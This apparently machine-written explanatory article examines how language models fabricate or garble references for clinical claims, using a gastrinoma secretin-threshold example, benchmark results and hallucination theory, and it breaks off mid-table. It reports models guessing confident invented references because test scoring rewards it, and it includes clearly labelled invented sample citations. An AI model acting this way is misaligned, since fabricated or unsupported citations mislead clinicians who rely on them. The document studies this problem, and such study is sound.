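# Getting references for clinical claims from large language models: recall from memory and literature search

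## What a reference is and the ways a model can get one wrong

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. A model learns to predict from its training text, a huge number of web pages, books and articles, including a good deal of medical writing. The model's training cutoff is the date after which little or none of that text was written. The model contains no information from papers published later.

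People who study, practise or write about medicine ask large language models for papers that support a clinical claim, which is a statement about a disease, a diagnosis or a treatment. A model can answer by recall from memory, producing the reference from what it learned in training, or it can answer after a search. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches an outside collection of documents when the question is asked and passes the results to the model, which then writes its answer. Many chatbots can work either way, depending on a setting, and the two kinds of answer can look much the same.

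### What a reference contains and what it is for

A reference describes a published work precisely enough for a reader to find it. For a journal article, Cedarville University's *AMA Style Quick Guide*, which summarizes the American Medical Association's format, lists the authors' surnames and initials, the title, the journal, the year, the volume and issue, the pages and the DOI. The DOI is a permanent identifier for the publication. A paper in PubMed, the main database of biomedical references and abstracts, also has a PMID, the number of its PubMed record. PubMed never changes or reuses a PMID, according to the Claremont Colleges Library.

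Much of this information is redundant, which helps anyone checking the reference. A reader can usually find the paper from the title alone, or from the journal, volume and first page. If the title and the DOI lead to different articles, the reference contains an error.

In medicine, a reference lets the reader judge the evidence for a statement. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) makes authors responsible for their references in its recommendations, *Preparing a Manuscript for Submission to a Medical Journal*. It says authors should cite original research where they can, because review articles do not always reflect it accurately. They should also verify each reference against PubMed or the original, make sure they are not relying on a retracted article, and be able to attest that each reference supports the statement it accompanies. Anyone who gives a reference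 is therefore vouching for it. According to *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), this means vouching that a verifiable source exists and that it supports the claim. Readers will tend to assume both when a model gives a reference, even if nobody has checked either.

### One claim and the papers around it

*Advancing Medical Artificial Intelligence Using a Century of Cases* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which models must name the paper cited at a given point in a published case discussion. Its example is the claim that a gastrin rise of more than 120 picograms per millilitre (pg/mL) after secretin is diagnostic of a gastrinoma.

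A gastrinoma is a rare tumour, usually in the duodenum or the pancreas, that releases gastrin, the hormone that makes the stomach produce acid. It causes Zollinger-Ellison syndrome, an illness with ulcers, reflux and diarrhoea. A very high fasting gastrin level together with a very acid stomach confirms the diagnosis, but many patients have gastrin levels that also occur in other conditions. These patients can have a secretin test. Konstantakou, Spyroglou and colleagues (2026), in *Functioning pancreatic neuroendocrine neoplasms*, describe how the doctor injects secretin, another gut hormone, into a vein and measures gastrin before the injection and six times in the following half hour. In most people with a gastrinoma, the gastrin level rises sharply after the injection.

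In *Serum gastrin in Zollinger-Ellison syndrome*, Berna, Hoffmann and colleagues (2006) examined how large a rise in gastrin should count as a positive test, using data from 293 patients at the US National Institutes of Health and several hundred more from the literature. They focused on patients whose fasting gastrin was less than ten times normal, the group that needs the test. A threshold of 200 pg/mL, then in wide use, detected 83% of those patients, while a threshold of 120 detected 94%. Nobody without the tumour tested positive at either threshold. They proposed 120 as the new criterion. Buckley and colleagues print the claim without naming its target reference, the one paper they count as correct, but the 2006 paper is the obvious candidate because it introduced the number.

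A model could instead cite any of several related papers. The full title of the 2006 paper marks it as Part II. Part I, by Berna, Hoffmann and colleagues (2006), has the same main title and appeared in the same journal issue, but it deals with fasting gastrin levels, a different measurement. An older study by Deveney, Deveney and colleagues, *Use of calcium and secretin in the diagnosis of gastrinoma (Zollinger-Ellison syndrome)*, found a gastrinoma in all 18 patients whose gastrin rose by 110 pg/mL or more after secretin. Any rise above 120 is also above 110, so that result supports the claim too, though with few patients. A review by Konstantakou and colleagues, published in October 2026, states the 120 criterion explicitly, but a model with a training cutoff before that month cannot recall it.

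Other papers conflict with the claim. The review *Hypergastrinemia* still gives a threshold of 200 pg/mL, so a patient whose gastrin rises by 150 tests negative by that criterion and positive by the other. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2013) gave the test to 27 patients whose stomachs made little or no acid and got four false positives. A positive result in such patients does not establish a gastrinoma, and Konstantakou and colleagues tell doctors to exclude low-acid states. The claim is a sound rule of thumb for the right patient but too strong as a universal statement.

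### Seven answers and three questions

We can classify a model's answer by asking whether the work exists, whether its details are right, and whether it supports the claim. The table does this for seven possible answers to a request for one paper supporting the gastrinoma claim. The answers are invented for illustration, although five of them refer to real papers.

| Invented answer | Outcome | Exists? | Details right? | Supports the claim? |
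|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berna and colleagues, "Serum gastrin in Zollinger-Ellison syndrome: II", *Medicine* 2006;85(6):331–364 | The right paper | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Berna and colleagues, "Serum gastrin in Zollinger-Ellison syndrome: II", *Medicine* 2004;85(6):295–330 | Bibliographic error | Yes | No, wrong year and pages | Yes |
| Halvorsen, Brandt and Oyelaran, "A 120 pg/mL gastrin increment after secretin: multicentre validation", *Pancreas* 2009;38(4):412–418 | Fabricated reference | No | Does not arise | Does not arise |
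| Berna and colleagues, "Serum gastrin in Zollinger-Ellison syndrome: I", *Medicine* 2006;85(6):295–330 | Real but irrelevant paper | Yes | Yes | No, it concerns fasting gastrin |
| Shah and colleagues, *Pancreas* 2013;42(6):932–936 | Real paper that contradicts the claim | Yes | Yes | No, it reports false positives |
| Deveney and colleagues, "Use of calcium and secretin in the diagnosis of gastrinoma" | Another paper that supports the claim | Yes | Yes, as far as they go | Yes |
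| "I cannot name a specific paper for this statement." | No answer | Does not arise | Does not arise | Does not arise |

Some bibliographic errors are harmless. A reader with the right title and the wrong year can still find the paper in seconds. The error in the table is more serious because pages 295–330 belong to Part I, so a reader who looks it up by page number will find a real article by the same group about the wrong measurement. In the fabricated reference, only the journal is real. The fabricated title fits the claim better than the real paper's title does, and a busy reader might well prefer it. Topaz and colleagues warn that fabricated references are often correctly formatted, with plausible dates and the names of real researchers, so readers can't reliably tell from appearance whether a reference is real.

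The line between an error and a fabrication is less clear than the table makes it look, and the same answer could be classified differently in different studies. Suppose a model offers "Secretin testing in 293 patients with Zollinger-Ellison syndrome", by Berna and Jensen, in *Medicine*, 2006 (also an invented answer). Both names are on the real paper, and the journal, year and number of patients are right, but the title is wrong. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, treat a work as real if they can find a match or near-match for both title and authors, and they class a wrong journal name as an error in a real reference. By that rule, the invented answer probably counts as a garbled reference to a real paper. Topaz and colleagues define a fabricated reference as one whose title matches no existing publication, which sounds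 stricter, but they also class informally shortened titles as errors rather than fabrications. Buckley and colleagues test only whether the model found the target reference. They use an LLM judge, a second language model that grades the first one's answers, to check for a complete match. This answer isn't a complete match, so it could count as a failure in their study.

Part I and the paper by Shah and colleagues are both unsupported citations when cited for this claim. The works are real and their details are correct, but they do not support the claim. Unsupported citations may be the worse hazard for a clinician, because a PubMed search confirms that the paper exists and the checking often stops there. Part I provides no evidence for the claim, while the paper by Shah and colleagues provides evidence against it, which a reader who sees only the citation would not suspect.

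References also differ in how well they support a claim. *Hypergastrinemia* covers the right test but gives the wrong number. Deveney and colleagues give a slightly different number but reach the same conclusion. The review by Konstantakou and colleagues gives exactly the right number but reports no new patients, so an author who follows the ICMJE's advice would trace the figure back to the original study. In *When fluency outpaces provenance*, Peng and Feng (2026) add the test of whether a source is adequate for the user's situation and purpose. The 2006 paper is an excellent reference for the threshold but would be a poor basis for diagnosing a patient with a shrunken, acid-free stomach.

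Whether the last two answers in the table count as failures depends on what the reference is for. A physician who wants evidence for the threshold can use Deveney and colleagues, even though a test that accepts only one target reference would count that answer as wrong. A refusal gives the physician no reference, but it also gives no false information, and a fair test should record it separately from a wrong answer.

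### What a "hallucination rate" counts

Researchers call false output from a language model a hallucination, and many studies of references report a hallucination rate, but the term has no fixed meaning. Walters and Wilder use it for any factually incorrect response, including a fabricated reference. Other writers use it only for fabricated references, or also include wrong details and unsupported citations.

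In a hypothetical example, a user asks a model for one reference for each of 100 claims. The model declines 20 times and gives 80 references. Ten of those are fabricated, 15 have a wrong detail but refer to real papers that support the claim, 20 have correct details but refer to real papers that don't support the claim, and 35 are correct in every respect.

| What the study counts | Calculation | Rate |
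|---|---|---|
| Fabricated references, out of all claims | 10 ÷ 100 | 10% |
| Fabricated references, out of all references given | 10 ÷ 80 | 12.5% |
| References with wrong details, out of references to real works | 15 ÷ 70 | 21% |
| Fabricated references and wrong details, out of all references given | 25 ÷ 80 | 31% |
| Any fault at all, out of all references given | 45 ÷ 80 | 56% |

All five figures are for the same model on the same day, and an author could report any of them in an abstract as the hallucination rate. The second is the fabrication rate in the strict sense, which is the number of fabricated references divided by the number of all references the model gave. A model can lower that rate by declining more often when it is unsure, without finding any more correct papers.

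Some studies count documents instead of references. One measure in Topaz and colleagues' audit of published papers is the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference. This share depends heavily on the length of the reference lists. If each reference had a 1% chance of being fabricated, independently of the others, about a third of papers with 40 references would contain at least one fabricated reference (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33).

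Accuracy figures also need careful reading because they can hide fabricated references. Buckley and colleagues ask for ten ranked references per claim and report top-10 accuracy, the share of claims for which the target reference appears anywhere among the ten. A model that lists the 2006 paper by Berna and colleagues tenth, after nine fabricated references, gets full credit for the gastrinoma claim despite a 90% fabrication rate on that claim.

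## Why a model asked from memory invents references

A model that answers from memory has no list of papers to consult. Training leaves it with a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which it uses to calculate a probability for every possible next token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) given the text so far. Software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model generates a reference in the same way as any other sentence.

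### Writing a reference token by token

Suppose a user asks for the paper behind the 120 pg/mL threshold in the secretin test. The model will probably begin with a surname, so its first tokens might spell "Berna", "Jensen" or another name that often appears in medical writing about gastrinomas. After "Berna", initials are very likely, then a comma and a co-author. The title follows, then a journal, year, volume and page range. At each step some token has the highest probability, whether or not the model ever learned the right one, and the software never checks that the paper exists.

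The format of a reference is much easier to learn than its details. Every reference in the training text is another example of the pattern, such as a four-digit year or a title about gastrin that sounds like other titles about gastrin. But a model can learn that the 2006 paper starts on page 331 only from mentions of that paper, because no rule predicts the page number. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish spelling, which follows patterns, from birthdays, which don't. They add that large models seldom get a birthday wrong if it is as widely repeated as Einstein's.

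Small uncertainties also add up. If a model had a 95% chance of getting each of eight details right, independently, it would produce a fully correct reference only 66% of the time (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). In practice, the details aren't independent. A model that has learned the title well has probably learned the journal too. Errors also affect what follows, because an invented surname becomes part of the text the model continues from, and it will then produce co-authors and a title that fit that surname.

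In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) think that generating text word by word is mostly not why models invent references. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a program that produced complete references all at once would have the same statistical problem. They allow that a model with limited computing power may begin a sentence that has no true ending.

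### The Good–Turing argument

Kalai and Vempala's own explanation starts from the Good–Turing estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing and which I. J. Good published in 1953. It estimates how likely the next mention of a published work is to be of a work that has not come up before. The estimate is the share of mentions so far that are the only mention of their work. If a training text has 10,000 mentions of published works, and 2,000 of them are the only mention of the work in question, the estimate is 2,000 ÷ 10,000, or 20%.

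This works because a mention picked at random from the 10,000 has a 20% chance of being the only mention of its work. If it is, someone who had read only the other 9,999 would not have seen that work. The chance that the next mention is of a new work should therefore also be about 20%.

A model that predicts text well has to reflect these odds. Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if the probabilities it gives to pieces of information match, on average, how often they occur in real text. Similarly, it rains on about 30% of the days for which a calibrated forecaster predicts a 30% chance of rain. A model that only produced works from its training text would give them 100% of its probability, when they should get 80%. A calibrated model leaves about 20% for works it has not seen. It cannot distinguish the real unseen works from the false ones, which are far more numerous, so nearly all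 of that 20% goes to works that don't exist.

The proof needs several assumptions, most of them generous to the model:

- The training text contains no false statements and at most one relevant fact per document.
- The documents are independent samples from a world that does not change.
- The facts are arbitrary, so that nobody could infer one from the others.
- Plausible falsehoods far outnumber facts.
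- No unseen statement looks more likely to be true than any other (the "regularity" assumption).

Under these conditions, with a probability of at least 99% over the possible training sets,

hallucination rate ≥ share of single mentions − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of documents. In the example, with one mention per document, the last term is 7/√10,000, or 7 percentage points. The guaranteed minimum for a perfectly calibrated model is therefore about 13%, even though the best estimate of the unseen share is 20%. With a billion documents the last term shrinks to about 0.02 percentage points.

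The third term can matter more. Each true birthday has 364 false alternatives, so for birthdays the term is 300/364, or 82 percentage points, and the bound is almost useless. The argument works better for references because the number of papers one could make up is practically unlimited. In 2025 Kalai and colleagues proved a version that does work for birthdays and also covers questions and "I don't know" answers. They use any model to sort true statements from false ones, counting a statement as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They then show that the model's rate of false output is at least about twice the rate at which it sorts wrongly. If the only way to tell a real title from an invented one is to have seen it, no method can sort unseen titles well.

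The regularity assumption is the one most open to doubt, since some unseen statements are more plausible than others. Kalai and Vempala also prove weaker versions of their result. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, points out that one of these has an error term that grows with the training text, so for a large enough text it no longer guarantees that the model will hallucinate.

Another objection is that some programs never hallucinate, such as one that always answers "I don't know" or one that only repeats sentences from an error-free training text. Kalai and colleagues agree, but reply that such programs are bad at predicting text, which is what the first stage of training, called pretraining, rewards. A well-trained model should end up roughly calibrated, because otherwise scaling some of its probabilities up or down would still improve its predictions. GPT-4 was well calibrated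 on a multiple-choice test after pretraining and less so after the later stages. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns deliberately made models less calibrated by concentrating probability on well-learned facts, and hallucination fell.

### Most papers appear more than once

Kalai and Vempala do not think their argument makes invented references inevitable. Authors and publishers want people to find their papers, and even an article that nobody cites will usually appear on its authors' CVs, on a university page and in several indexes. Apart from very recent papers, few are therefore mentioned only once, so the unseen share should be low. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be the cause instead. A model's parameters have to encode a great deal besides article titles, and a title that appeared twenty times in the training data may still be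 poorly stored.

This concession means that the theorem alone can't explain why models invent papers on well-studied subjects. The theorem may be more relevant to the link between a paper and a claim. The title of the 2006 gastrin paper must appear in many places, but sentences that connect it with a rise of 120 pg/mL after secretin will be far rarer, and for an obscure claim there might be only one. Kalai and Vempala do not discuss such links. The links also aren't wholly arbitrary, because a title usually gives some clue to what a paper found, so the bound would apply only loosely.

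### Why later training leaves guessing in place

After pretraining, developers train the model to behave as an assistant. This post-training could in principle teach it to decline whenever it has no paper to offer. For this reason, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, the company's summary of the 2025 paper, rejects the idea that hallucinations are inevitable. However, models still guess after post-training.

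Kalai and colleagues blame invented answers on how language models are tested. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right is therefore worth 0.05 points on average and declining is worth zero, so guessing always scores higher on average. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined in 2025 used this scoring. Top-10 accuracy also scores a wrong answer the same as no answer.

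Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold in the question and base the penalty for a wrong answer on it. If the threshold is t, a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for this case, but its formula gives 3.) If a model is 40% sure of a reference, giving that reference has an expected score of 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 points, so the model does better to decline. The table shows the expected score for other cases.

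| Chance that the answer is right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (50% threshold) | Penalty 3 (75% threshold) | Penalty 9 (90% threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −5.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Model declines | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the paper, adds some evidence from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini declined to answer far more often and made many fewer errors, yet o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy.

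They also tried a simple fix on four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice, compared its answers and declined to answer if they disagreed. This reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the fix improved the score at every penalty for wrong answers. The experiment shows which scoring rule favours a fix, but not that scoring rules made the models guess in the first place.

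Another result from the same experiment fits the theory less well. Without the fix, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by declining every question. They declined more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough, even though they were given the scoring rule. Training may have left a habit of answering that an instruction couldn't override, or the models' confidence may have been a poor guide to whether they were right. In the second case, changing the incentives would solve only part of the problem.

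Besides public tests, training on human preferences can also encourage this habit. In one common form of post-training, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model is trained to produce answers that the second scores highly. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), these raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A complete, well-formatted reference looks confident, and a rater who doesn't check it has no reason to mark it down.

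### Signals for familiar and unfamiliar names

A model can decline at the right moments only if it has some internal sign that it has nothing stored on the subject, and two studies have found such signs.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked small open models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got everything wrong. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate signals, only a few of which are active at once. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, they found one signal that was active almost only on known items and another almost only on unknown ones, across all four kinds of item. The Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" activated the first signal, and the non-existent "Turquoise Submarine"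 activated the second.

These signals affect what the model does. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the model 100 questions about unknown items. When they strengthened the "unknown" signal, the model declined to answer nearly every time, and it could also decline to answer about a famous player. When they removed that signal from the model's parameters, it declined much less often. Strengthening the "known" signal made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it would otherwise have declined to answer about. The effects were weaker in two larger models. The signals came from the version of the model without assistant training, which suggests that assistant training uses a distinction the model had already learned in pretraining.

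Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how groups of internal signals strengthen or weaken one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They found a similar arrangement. A group of signals they label "can't answer" seems to be active by default when a user asks a question. A familiar name activates "known answer" signals, which suppress this group. The model answers basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown name, it apologizes and says it can find no record of such a sports figure. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" signals for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

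In one example, the researchers asked the model to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, and it said that it couldn't do so with confidence. When they asked for one by Andrej Karpathy, a much better-known AI researcher, it offered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a real and famous paper that Karpathy did not write. The "known answer" signals were weakly active for Karpathy's name, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined. The likely explanation is that the model recognized Karpathy's name but recalled none of his papers, and that recognizing the name was enough to switch off its default refusal.

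The same thing could easily happen with a clinical claim. "Gastrinoma" and "secretin" are common in medical text, so a model may treat them as known subjects even if it hasn't memorized a paper on the threshold. If so, invented references should be most common on subjects that appear often in a model's training text but whose individual papers it hasn't memorized, though neither study tested this.

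The evidence has other limits. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose their examples from the successes. They had to change the signals by large amounts to get interesting effects, and activating the "unknown name" signals was not enough to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan. The Karpathy example is a single prompt, in which the model attributed a real paper to the wrong author. Both studies used small or lightweight models from 2024, and larger models may handle the decision differently.

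### Asking for the authors several times

In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3, the original ChatGPT, GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2, all now outdated. They asked each model for five titles on each of 200 computer science topics. They then searched Bing for all 1,000 titles from each model and counted a title as invented if the search found no match. The share of invented titles ranged from 46.8% for GPT-4 to 76.7% for the middle-sized Llama 2.

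They then tested whether a model could identify references it had invented. They asked it whether each paper existed, repeating each form of the question ten times. They also borrowed a technique from police interviews, in which detectives question witnesses separately and compare their answers. In three separate sessions they asked the model who wrote the paper, then had it estimate how much the three lists of authors overlapped. The lists often agreed for real papers, but for invented ones the model tended to name different people each time.

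For GPT-4, the author question scored 0.88 and the best form of the direct question scored 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of real and invented titles. The author question worked better than the direct ones for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2, and combining the two worked best for every model. None of these methods worked well on the smallest Llama 2.

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the fault may lie partly in how models generate text, since the same parameters that produced an invented title could often be used to detect it afterwards. Later studies found internal signals that are consistent with this. But the test can miss an invented title. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and then named the same two authors, Hillier and Lieberman, in all three sessions. Hillier and Lieberman wrote a real book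 called *Introduction to Operations Research*. A model can consistently name the same authors for a work that does not exist if the title strongly suggests them. The test can also wrongly flag a real title when the model has learned the title but not its authors. Missed inventions could be a worse problem in medicine than in computer science, because a few groups may dominate a narrow medical subject.

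### Three causes of a wrong reference

A model can give a wrong reference because the paper was not in its training data, because the paper was there but the model mixes it up with similar ones, or because the training text was wrong. These errors may look the same to the user. The table gives an invented example of each from the gastrinoma literature, with the evidence that would identify the cause.

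| Cause | Example | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| The model never saw the paper | A user wants the review of October 2026, but the training cutoff is earlier | The training text does not contain the title, and repeated questions about the authors produce different names |
| The model blends the paper with similar ones | The model gives Part II of the 2006 study the page numbers of Part I | The training text contains the paper, the wrong details belong to related papers, and the model gives the right ones when the question includes more of the reference |
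| The training text was wrong | A later article misprints the page numbers and the model repeats them | The same error appears in the training text, and the model repeats it consistently |

The first cause is the easiest to isolate, because a model can't have seen a paper published after its training cutoff. This is one reason to expect accuracy to change with publication date. To check whether a model saw an older paper, a researcher would need to search the training text, which developers rarely publish. Agrawal and colleagues searched the web instead, reasoning that most published titles appear there.

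The evidence for blending is mainly titles that look like combinations of real ones. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of "Privacy-Preserving Attribute-Based Access Control in Cloud Computing", an invented title that could combine two real ones. One of these has the same wording except that it ends with "for Grid Computing", and the other is simply "Access Control in Cloud Computing". A more recent study of ChatGPT-5's orthopaedic references also found blended titles. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) suspect that invented web addresses arise in a similar way.

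Such examples are only weak evidence of blending, because titles in a narrow field share most of their vocabulary. Almost any plausible invented title will look like a mixture of two real ones, even if the model never saw the paper the user needed. A better test would use a model whose training text is public. A researcher could choose papers that appear in that text a known number of times, some with many similar papers and some with few, and check whether details from the similar papers turn up in the model's errors. If blending is the main cause, the model should make more errors on papers with many similar ones than on equally common papers with few.

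Errors in the training text are the hardest to catch by questioning the model, because it has learned the wrong reference in the same way as a right one. It should give the same answer every time and pass Agrawal and colleagues' test. Such errors may become more common. Topaz and colleagues' audit found fabricated references in published papers, and a model trained on those papers can learn the fabricated references as if they were real.

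Cleaner training text would help with copied errors but would do little when the model never saw a paper or stored it badly. Looking papers up at the time of the question can help with both unseen and badly stored papers. Kalai and Vempala point out that a lookup makes sense even if the database contains only the training text, since a database keeps each title exactly and a model may not.

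## How often references from memory are right, model by model

Some tests check whether a model names one particular paper, while others count how many of its references exist. A model can do well on one kind and badly on the other. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right paper from memory more often than any other model in the main medical test, but in a computer science test about 60% of the titles it gave without search matched no known work.

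### The masked reference in CPC-Bench

The main medical test, which the gastrinoma claim comes from, is part of CPC-Bench, a set of ten tasks that Buckley and colleagues built from the clinicopathological conferences (CPCs) in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In each conference, an expert physician reasons through a difficult case from Massachusetts General Hospital and cites the literature. For the Literature Search task, the researchers extracted the citations from 937 diagnostic cases published between 2000 and February 2025. They used a language model to filter out poor examples and removed near-duplicate titles, which left 5,286 examples, and set aside some of these for testing.

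In each example, the model receives the 500 characters before a masked citation, the 500 characters after it and the date of publication. It must return ten ranked references, each with a title, first author, journal and year but no volume, page range or DOI. An LLM judge then compares them with the target reference. The model gets far more help than most users would give, because 1,000 characters is a long paragraph and the date rules out every later paper.

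The first version of the paper, from September 2025, gave these scores for models without search on 1,076 claims.

| Model, no search | Top-10 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49% |
| o3 | 32% |
| o4-mini | 25% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 14% |
| Other models | 2–5% |

Even the best model therefore failed to list the right paper for about half the claims, with ten attempts at each. The success rate is likely to be lower for a user who asks for a single reference, since the right paper may be anywhere in the list of ten.

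A revised version followed in 2026 under a new title, *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*. It uses only 659 claims, and the scores are lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the target for 44% of claims (95% confidence interval 40% to 48%) and o3 for 27% (24% to 31%). Letting o3 search a database doubled its score to 54%.

The revised paper does not explain why the test shrank. It describes the test set as 20% of the 5,286 examples, or about 1,057, which is close to the old count of 1,076 claims but far from the new count of 659. If the new claims are a subset of the old ones and the models' answers did not change, the dropped claims were easier than the rest. Gemini would have found the target for about 57% of them and o3 for about 40%. Removing repeated references to famous papers could have this effect, but so could other kinds of filtering. A different sample of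 claims might also account for part of the drop, and either way, Gemini's fall from 49% to 44% is not evidence that it got worse.

Neither version reports how many of the suggested references were fabricated. The main text of the revision reports that the LLM judge agreed with physicians about 85% of the time on diagnoses and testing plans, but it gives no such figure for matching references. Matching titles is easier than comparing diagnoses, so the judge may well be more reliable at it. It is less clear how the judge treats a reference with the right title but the wrong year.

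The cases and their reference lists may also have been in the models' training text. If so, a model might recall the discussant's citations without otherwise connecting the claim to the paper. Buckley and colleagues acknowledge this problem and report similar performance on newer cases that are unlikely to have been in the training text.

The published citation scores are for models from 2025 or earlier. The revision uses GPT-5.4 only in a separate experiment on rare diseases. Researchers can submit newer models to a public leaderboard.

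### The first counts of fabricated references

Researchers began counting fabricated references soon after ChatGPT appeared. According to Rao and colleagues, Alkaissi and McFarlane (2023) were the first to document them. They got five references on a medical topic from ChatGPT. None of the five titles existed, and the PubMed numbers all belonged to unrelated papers.

Walters and Wilder's study of the same year is the usual baseline. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics from many disciplines and checked all 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references, and GPT-4 fabricated 18%. In medicine, Chelli and colleagues (2024) tested references for systematic reviews and reported hallucination rates of 28.6% for GPT-4 and 91.4% for Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. All these models are now obsolete, so the figures are useful mainly as a starting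 point.

### Ten smaller models in four fields

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, tested ten small and mid-sized models without search on 101 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. Naser told each model to list at least eight papers on a topic and to include only papers it was confident existed. Software looked up all 69,557 references in CrossRef, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar and scored each match out of 100, with 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. A reference that scored below 80 in all three databases counted as hallucinated. Naser also recalculated the hallucination rates with a cutoff of 65.

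| Model, no search | References given | Unmatched, cutoff 80 | Unmatched, cutoff 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 3,555 | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 3,293 | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8,471 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8,105 | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7,824 | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6,802 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 7,976 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7,745 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
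| Llama 4 Scout | 8,952 | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

The headline range of 11.4% to 56.8% uses the stricter cutoff, so it includes real papers cited with wrong details as well as fabricated references. For example, a reference with a perfect title but the wrong authors and year gets 60 points and counts as hallucinated, although the paper exists. Naser had another model with web search check 75 references that scored between 65 and 79, and 71 turned out to be real. References in that band make up 58% of all those counted as hallucinated in the audit. The last column is therefore closer to a fabrication rate, though it still includes some real papers with badly garbled details.

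Some prompts also gave the model a list of papers and asked it to pick the five most relevant, which tests selection rather than memory. The totals in the table appear to include those answers, which lowers the rates of unmatched references. Across all ten models, 41.7% of references were unmatched at the stricter cutoff, but the rate was 55.0% when models recalled foundational papers from memory and 74.1% when they recalled recent ones. Because the overall rate is lower than both, the total must include many references from other prompts, probably the ones that supplied a list.

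This matters most for GPT-5-mini, which appears to do best. The number of responses in the audit suggests that each model answered about 606 prompts from memory and another 606 with a list. If GPT-5-mini picked five papers from every list, about 3,030 of its 3,555 references came from the lists and around 525 came from memory, fewer than one per prompt. Most of those 525 would have to be unmatched, since the model had 406 unmatched references in all. This reconstruction is rough, and it fails for GPT-5-nano, which had more unmatched references than the calculation allows. But GPT-5-mini clearly gave far fewer references from memory than the eight per prompt it was asked for, so its overall unmatched rate of 11.4% is a poor measure of how reliable those few were.

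Naser also included a control condition in which the models explained the same topics but were told not to cite any papers, authors or references. None of the 3,030 responses contained a reference. Naser concludes that prompts induce fabricated references and that models have no intrinsic tendency to produce them. But the result shows only that all ten models can follow an instruction not to cite. It doesn't show what they would do if a user asked a medical question without mentioning sources.

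### Thirteen models that had to fill the list

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, took the opposite approach and used a prompt that ruled out an empty answer. They asked 13 models for exactly 10, 20 or 30 "realistic and credible references" related to a given paper in each of 40 areas of computer science. Software extracted 331,809 references and searched for each title in academic databases and then on the web. Regardless of authors and year, it accepted a reference if the title was at least roughly 90% similar to a known one, which allows for a difference of a word or two. The researchers checked 400 of the rejected references by hand and found that the software had correctly rejected 392.

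The headline rates, from 14.23% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 94.93% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B, combine results from runs with and without search. The table shows the results without search.

| Model, no search | References with no matching title |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 14.7% |
| GLM-4.5 | 21.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-Max | 23.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 42.3% |
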